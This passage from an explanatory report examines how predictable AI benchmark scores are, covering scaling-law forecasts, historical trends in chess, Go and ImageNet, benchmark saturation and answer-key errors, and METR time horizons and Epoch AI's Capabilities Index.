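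Some jumps also seem to be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes discontinuities that remain under smoother scoring. In some experiments, researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, and the results fall into two groups, as if some runs had learned the task and others had not. The average over many runs rises gradually with model size, but a developer who trains one large model gets one of the two outcomes. Schaeffer and colleagues argued only that some published cases of emergence were products of the analysis, and did not claim that emergence was impossible.

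### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are no easier to forecast, even though a model only has to pick one option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) worked out why by using five families of models to follow individual questions from twelve benchmarks through the calculation that produces a score.

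The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer among everything it could write. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets a point if the correct option has the highest rescaled probability.

At the first stage, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rose reliably with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in a science benchmark. After the rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final conversion into right or wrong lowered that share further.

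A model's score on a multiple-choice task is hard to predict because it depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the correct option out of four. It gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Larger models often give higher probabilities to both the correct and wrong options. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones has varied by orders of magnitude.

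These effects don't reliably cancel when a tester averages over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score, which uses squared errors in the probabilities, doesn't restore the lost predictability either. This slightly complicates the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made the jumps in LaMDA's results disappear, because a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

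### Fitting scores directly to compute

OpenAI had already made a prediction of this type for GPT-4, alongside its forecast of the model's loss. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes fitting, to a group of problems P,

average over P of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. This has the same form as the scoring argument. If a program is right with probability e^(−L × loss), then −log(pass rate) equals L × loss, and it will follow a power law whenever the loss on those programs does.

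OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then predicted GPT-4's pass rates from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other predictions were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI charted the result but gave no numerical error.

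OpenAI had to exclude the hardest problems because the method only works if small models sometimes solve each problem. The negative logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite, and a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 takes many attempts to measure. The formula also describes the average over a group of problems, and the company warned that performance on a single problem could get worse as models grew.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a rough idea of how far such a curve can be extrapolated. It back-tests forecasts on Pythia, a family of openly available models, by predicting the 12-billion-parameter model's scores from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when some of those models were within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Without such models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI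 did better when it extrapolated by a factor of 1,000, perhaps because its models were more closely matched and it had chosen problems on which they gave a clear signal.

### Going through loss in two steps

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted the benchmark scores of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps. Meta first trained small models, with up to 10^22 FLOP, measured how the loss on a benchmark's correct answers fell with compute, and extended this trend to the planned model. It then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy, adding the older and larger Llama 2 models to cover the part of the curve that the small models couldn't reach. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the final score.

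Predicting in two steps helps because loss on the correct answers keeps improving while accuracy is still at chance, so even models that fail the task provide information. But any error in the first step carries into the second. The second step also needs models that are already good at the task, and no such models exist for a completely new ability.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to predict the accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of smaller models with about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. On four multiple-choice tasks, their predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. That is about as accurate as task forecasts get, although *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large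 Language Model Training* (2025) notes that the strong fits come from tests in which the model ranks a fixed set of options. The same accuracy may not carry over to tasks such as writing a long program.

Four tasks are also too few to show how often the method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study whose results had suggested that task scores follow loss in a simple way:

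score = a · e^(cx) + b

Here x is the model's error on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants for each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted the formula closely. On the other 28, the score fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered too widely to use, or showed no trend.

The choice of held-out text could even reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. The order flipped when Lourie and colleagues measured the error on computer code instead of web text. They also compared two studies that shared some tasks and training data. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices.

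The 39% figure is probably too low an estimate of the share of tasks that can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores became a straight line after a simple transformation, so a task that followed a perfect S-curve could count as a failure. Some failures also came from studying too narrow a range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models all had similar losses, but it did show one in the other study, where losses varied more. Still, a forecaster usually doesn't know beforehand which of the 46 cases a new task will resemble, so they would need to check that the task's curve is stable before trusting it.

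### Averages and general ability

Forecasts are much more accurate for an average over many tasks than for a single task. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using eleven model designs whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. He fitted curves to the models trained with less compute and extended them by a factor of ten in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

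An 18-point error can be the difference between a mediocre model and a good one, though Owen's forecasts for single tasks were still better than chance. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks, and if their errors were independent, averaging would reduce an 18-point error to about 4 points. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that some of the error is shared across tasks, as it would be if a new model were generally better or worse than its compute implied.

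Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto tried to measure that shared part in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models rather than training new ones, and used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few combined scores that reproduce most of the differences in a table. Three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models.

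Within a family of models, these measures of general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The families differed mainly in how much compute they needed to reach the same level. Ruan and colleagues then used only weaker models to fit an S-curve relating general ability to the score on a harder task, and checked the curve on stronger models. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed the curve. Ruan and colleagues could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions with tools.

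This makes sudden abilities look much less mysterious, partly because data from 100 models fills in the gaps that made gradual improvement look like a jump. But the method predicts a new model's score on a task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which indicate how good it is in general. Forecasting next year's score on the task therefore requires first predicting how good next year's models will be in general.

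### A forecast for agents, one year later

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) made such a forecast in February 2025 for a date that has now passed. It compared six methods of predicting a benchmark score from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two methods predicted the score directly, two first predicted a measure of general ability like Ruan's, and two first predicted the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

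They back-tested the methods on 38 models. The method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from its Elo rating, came second. They chose it because developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models, and almost all of those models have an Elo rating. They then forecast scores for January 2026, for a simple agent and for the best agents that developers would build.

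The main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent must fix. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87%. The best published scores were a little over 80% by then. Anthropic, for instance, announced 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was about 6 points too high, but it was closer than a forecast of no change. That would have been about 16 points too low, because the top score on the leaderboard was about 65% in January 2025.

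The forecast for a simple agent was much less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues gave their own agent only a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages, and predicted a score of 54%. SWE-bench's leaderboard for a minimal agent, which has only a command line, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at about 74%. The set-ups differ, so the 20-point gap is approximate, but it is too large for those differences to explain. Models had become good enough at managing long tasks that elaborate software around them mattered less. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

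The near miss on the best agents may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because flaws in the benchmark probably lowered the scores. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

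On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the predictions were 55% for a simple agent and 66% for the best. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of the challenges it ran, given 30 attempts at each. Allowing that many attempts raises a score considerably, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that progress was faster than forecast. The prediction for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 matches an expert's reference solution. This prediction is harder to check because RE-Bench scores depend heavily on how many hours and attempts an agent gets.

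With the same method, year and benchmark, one forecast was 6 points too high and another was about 20 points too low, so even the direction of the error was hard to predict.

### When a forecast is worth trusting

Prediction works best when a developer scales up its own recipe. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes recent evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the developer changes the model's size, design or tokeniser, but not when the data change. This explains why Meta and OpenAI could forecast their own models over a factor of 1,000 or more, while comparisons between companies are much rougher. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with nearly identical losses but substantially different task scores.

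Training after the first stage causes a similar problem. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can change task scores substantially while first-stage compute stays the same. A forecast based only on that compute can't predict the change. When researchers keep such factors fixed in controlled experiments, accuracy often does follow a simple power law in compute.

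The forecaster also needs scores that have risen above the floor, or a finer measure that is already changing, such as loss on the correct answers. If models have only scored zero on a small test, the next generation might learn the task, or no later model might ever learn it. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks, as Owen's errors of 6 points for averages and 18 for single tasks show, but they are less useful for learning about one dangerous or valuable ability.

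More flexible methods may reduce the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the training histories of existing models to learn how scores tend to change, instead of assuming an S-curve. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curve formulas, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs earlier scores from the same model, so it is closer to predicting how a training run will continue than to predicting the performance of a new system that has no scores yet.

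Most of these tests involve fairly small models and short questions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that researchers had not tested the earlier scaling-law methods on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These benchmarks are closer to the abilities people now want to forecast, and a 2-point error on school science questions is weak evidence of how large the error would be on them.

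## What pattern have benchmark scores followed over the decades?

Researchers measured AI progress for decades before language models. Some of the older data series are long enough to test a simple forecasting rule, which is to draw a line through past results and extend it by five years.

### Chess, Go and image recognition

Chess has the longest record. Players measure strength in Elo points, which depend on results against other players. A program with a lead of d points over its opponent should average

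1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 50 points gives 0.57, and a lead of 250 gives 0.81.

The best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other, recorded fairly smooth progress from 1985 to 2007. At almost any time in those years, extending the trend in a straight line would have roughly predicted the ratings five years later. The ratings show nothing unusual in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

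The rule then failed twice. In 2008 the top rating jumped about four years ahead of the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Grace attributed the jump to a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, which arrived at the same time as the association's switch to faster computers. Over the next few years the top rating hardly moved. Extending the trend from 2003 would therefore have underestimated the 2008 rating, and extending it from 2008 would have overestimated the 2013 rating by roughly 250 points. Growth later resumed, and the top rating reached 3,558 in July 2020, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

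Whether this counts as linear or exponential progress depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) uses the straight line in Elo to argue that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms can produce slower-than-exponential improvements in performance. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Both descriptions fit the data, because at 50 points a year, a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year and double every 2.4 years. A forecaster can use either scale, but a change of pace is easier to spot on the one where past progress forms a straight line.

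Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone of handicap is an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Progress varied from year to year. In one series of matches against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and in another three years it didn't fall at all. Still, extending the trend in 2008 would have roughly predicted how strong programs were in 2013.

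A trend line drawn in 2011 would have greatly underestimated how strong Go programs were in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the first victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". Estimates of how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend range from a few years to a decade.

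Part of the jump came from greater resources, since individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier programs. But faster hardware during play can't explain most of it. Grace reports that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which implies a lead of about 1,080 points. An older program would have needed nearly 2,000 times as much computing power to gain that much, even if each doubling had kept adding 100 points. AlphaGo did better because it added neural networks to the search method the others used. The faster pace continued in 2017, when AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

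In image recognition, the main series of scores comes from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. A program made an error if the correct label wasn't among its five best guesses. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4%, while every other team got 25% or more.

The ImageNet contest was only two years old, so nobody could have drawn a five-year trend. A line through its first two results would have predicted an error of about 16% in 2015. That year's winner had an error of 3.6%, lower than the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for the better of two human annotators.

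AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three years ahead of a linear trend in the error rate, four years ahead of one in its logarithm, and six years ahead of one in its reciprocal. The last two trends are more plausible, because reducing an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. With only two earlier results, forecasters could not determine which trend to use.

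AlexNet used a type of network that Yann LeCun had developed decades earlier. In an email that Grace quotes, LeCun wrote that AlexNet's result had stunned the whole field. He credited a very efficient program for training the network on graphics chips, something the contest's past scores contained no information about.

### How common sudden jumps are

The research group AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

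Of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts study, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb, clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. These figures are too high to use as a general base rate, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The chess and ImageNet series had no jump as long as ten years, and Go was not one of the case studies.

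This is only weak evidence that AI progress is smooth enough to forecast. A jump counts as more years of progress when the earlier trend was slow. The atomic bomb counts as about 7,000 years partly because explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight in the previous thousand years (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Image recognition was already improving quickly, so AlexNet counts as only three to six years of progress, but it still made five-year forecasts useless.

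### Predicting the next record

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tried to predict only the size of the next improvement on a record. They began with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible. Their data included 1,731 records across 25 speedrunning categories, but no more than 14 successive best results for any AI benchmark.

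Each new speedrunning record tends to be a smaller improvement than the last, and the size of the improvement falls as a power law of the number of records so far. Erdil and Sevilla fitted this pattern to the first ten records in each category and predicted the rest. Their average error was 3.20%, compared with 3.33% for a rule that always predicts no improvement, a small but very consistent difference. They also used a second model, for the timing of records, to forecast the record time eight weeks ahead. The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change.

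For AI benchmarks they used the formula

log(ℓ(R_t) − ℓ(R_(t+1))) = α + β · log(t) + noise

R_t is the error rate of the t-th record, and ℓ(R) = log(R/(1−R)) converts it to log-odds so that improvements at error rates of 50% and 2% can be compared. The constant α differs between benchmarks. The estimate of β is about −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

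The model also predicted AI benchmark records more accurately than a baseline that assumed no improvement. Its average error in predicting the last improvement on 254 benchmarks was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for the baseline. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3%, so we can't tell from these data whether AI records follow a power law as speedrunning records do.

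This test is fairly easy to pass. It included only improvements, so a rule that predicted "no improvement" was certain to be wrong. The model also doesn't predict when the next AI record will come. Its 95% range for the size of an improvement is very wide, from about a seventh of the central estimate to seven times it. On the log-odds scale, AlexNet's improvement was 4.7 times the previous year's, which is well inside a range that wide.

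Erdil and Sevilla also found no sign that AI benchmarks were close to their limits. With β above −1, the improvements shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so under the formula the error rate falls toward zero. They doubted that this would last, because most benchmarks probably contain some errors that no system can avoid. Their data ended in November 2021, and systems have since come close to the maximum score on many benchmarks.

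### From launch to saturation

The next table tracks scores on six benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software problems from the previous section. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions from many academic fields, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has research-level mathematics problems. The three ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, and in the third it must learn how an unfamiliar game works by playing it.

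| Benchmark | Early score | Middle score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (mid-2024) | 76% (December 2024) | 98% (2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 65% (January 2025) | 94% (April 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% (January 2025) | 38% (November 2025) | 57% (April 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 54% (December 2025) | 85% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% (July 2025) | 31% (January 2026) | 98% (September 2026) |
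| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30% (July 2026) | 63% (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs those tests. Most of the scores for SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam come from announcements by the models' developers, including Anthropic's April 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the first and last FrontierMath scores and reports that Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, now considers the tier saturated.

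ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019, shows the typical pattern most clearly. General language models scored near zero for about four years, from GPT-3's 0% in 2020 to GPT-4o's 5% in 2024, although programs written specially for the test did better. About seven months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 76%.

A curve like this doesn't require any sudden change in the models. Suppose that the odds of solving a problem grow tenfold in every interval of time:

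| Intervals passed | Success rate | Average number solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 91% | 45 |
| 6 | 99% | 49.5 |

The rate of progress is the same throughout, but almost all the visible improvement happens in three of the six intervals. Chess ratings don't have this problem because programs play opponents of similar strength, so the test gets harder as the programs improve.

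While models score near zero on a benchmark, it is almost impossible to tell from the scores how soon the models will improve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the score rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, so the odds of success grew about 770-fold, or tenfold every five months. If the odds had grown at the same pace before the benchmark's launch, the success rate in July 2024 would have been about 0.02%. A researcher who tested that year's best model on 50 such problems would almost certainly have seen a score of zero, and would have seen the same if models had been ten years away from solving any of them.

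Transatlantic travel had a similar floor. Planes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace argues that the first intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump, and that people could have predicted it by tracking rocket speeds.

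Real benchmarks follow the simple curve only loosely. Their problems vary in difficulty, which makes the middle of the curve less steep. Developers also choose where the curve starts. Humanity's Last Exam excluded candidate questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch.

Benchmark scores can rise again after a plateau. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if the best scores are bunched together but low, in which case a new kind of model may start the scores rising again. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that the error rate for transcribing conversations was approaching a limit of 20–50% of words. Five years later, Microsoft reported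 an error rate of 5.1% on a standard set of telephone calls.

Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. The count depends heavily on how they handled test size. They treated each test as much smaller than it was so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate. If the best model scores 82% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 77%, their index is 0.84 out of 1, which they class as high saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be 0.02, or low. When they used the real sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed.

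### Changes and errors in the tests

FrontierMath's first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. Correcting a wrong answer key raises the score of any model that had already answered correctly, so part of the rise since 2025 may come from the corrections. They can't account for most of a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they could easily change when it appears to have happened.

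Humanity's Last Exam has similar problems. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. If that is correct, a chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly would still get a mediocre score, and models' scores could level off well below 100% more because of errors in the answer key than because of the models' limitations.

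High scores can also be suspicious. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 94% on SWE-bench Verified means that it failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit found faulty. It may have passed them legitimately, because a faulty test can reject some correct solutions and accept others. But OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview kept its lead over the company's previous model when Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

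Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with public test data were no more likely to saturate than private ones, even though keeping test questions private should reduce leakage. This is weak evidence because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private.

When developers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, forecasters need a way to convert old scores into new ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this using six models with scores on both the MMLU exams and their harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU went with a 1.3-point gain on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the two gains were almost equal. Costa calculates that detecting even a 10% difference between the gains would take about 23 models, so a curve that joins the two tests can have a bend that nobody would notice. This problem is larger for indices that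 combine many benchmarks.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester allows. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's score rose from 76% to 88% when it could use 172 times as much. Scores depend too on the harness, the software that passes the problem to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages what it can remember from earlier steps.

The largest documented harness effect may be on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the model, both from 3 September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can see at one time.

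Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37 points apart. That gap is larger than Astra's gain at 62.7% over the best score in July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, and a forecaster tracking progress between models should do the same. The 99.9% is more relevant to what a developer can get out of Astra with suitable software. Plotting it on the same curve as July's 30.2% would more than double the apparent progress in those six weeks.

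## Is there a steady overall trend in capability, and has its pace changed?

A benchmark that saturates within two years can't show whether AI is improving faster than it was five years ago. Two measures cover a longer period. METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long they take people, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single score for each model from dozens of overlapping benchmarks.

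### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR timed software engineers attempting it. A task usually got about four attempts, and its "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful ones. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a machine-learning model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that METR had no usable timings for 29% of these tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

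An AI system then gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The time the AI takes doesn't count. A horizon of 12 hours means the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, though the AI might finish it in 20 minutes.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to these successes and failures:

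log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The constant α is higher for better models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = α/β. At p = 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. These horizons imply a β of about 0.41, which means that each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by a third. With that β, the model would have a 96% chance of success on tasks that take a person one minute and a 28% chance on tasks that take 24 hours.

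Finally, METR takes the models that set a new record, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points to form a line.

### How Epoch AI puts different benchmarks on one scale

The ECI doesn't need human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which estimates how capable every model is and how difficult every benchmark is at the same time:

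score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between them into a score from 0 to 100%, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, and both results imply a capability of 2. The latest model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The newer model connects the other two because it was tested on both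 benchmarks. In practice the difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models provide little information for comparing the benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both using WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Epoch AI's published index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

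A single number can't show that a model is good at one thing and poor at another. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Estimates of a new benchmark's difficulty are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think theirs are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because almost no model has done well on them yet.

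To compare the two measures, Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models with METR horizons, fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and used it to predict the horizons of the other 40%. Capability explained 85% of the variation in those horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. The two measures therefore agree quite well, but they are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on programming and other work that a computer can check.

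### The pace since 2019

Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) introduced its larger set of tasks, the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, the same as on the old tasks. METR had not retested the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so this estimate combines their old horizons with new ones for later models.

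The doubling time is shorter if the trend line starts at a later date. The table shows METR's estimates from January 2026, with the 95% intervals that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes for the first two.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

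Extending the trend at 17 times a year gives a very different forecast from extending it at 3.6. But the three periods overlap, and the estimate for the last one relies on the fewest models. People also tend to choose a later starting date after noticing that recent progress looks fast, which exaggerates the change.

The new tasks account for some of the acceleration too. For the seven models in his audit that METR had measured on both task sets, Costa found that one doubling on the old set corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a doubling time of 131 days on the new tasks would have been about 158 days on the old ones. That is still well below 196 days, so the change of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

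METR changed its tasks again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Reports put the doubling time across the old and new tasks at 3.6 months (about 110 days), or about tenfold growth a year. This is slower than the 89 days in the table, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown because the tasks and models are different.

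Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score also has risen by about 15 points a year since around April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. The best score rises only when a model sets a new record, which happens too rarely to date the change to within a few months. Reasoning models could therefore have caused it, even though OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, five months after the estimated date.

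*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested for acceleration by checking whether curves that allow for it make better forecasts. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead.

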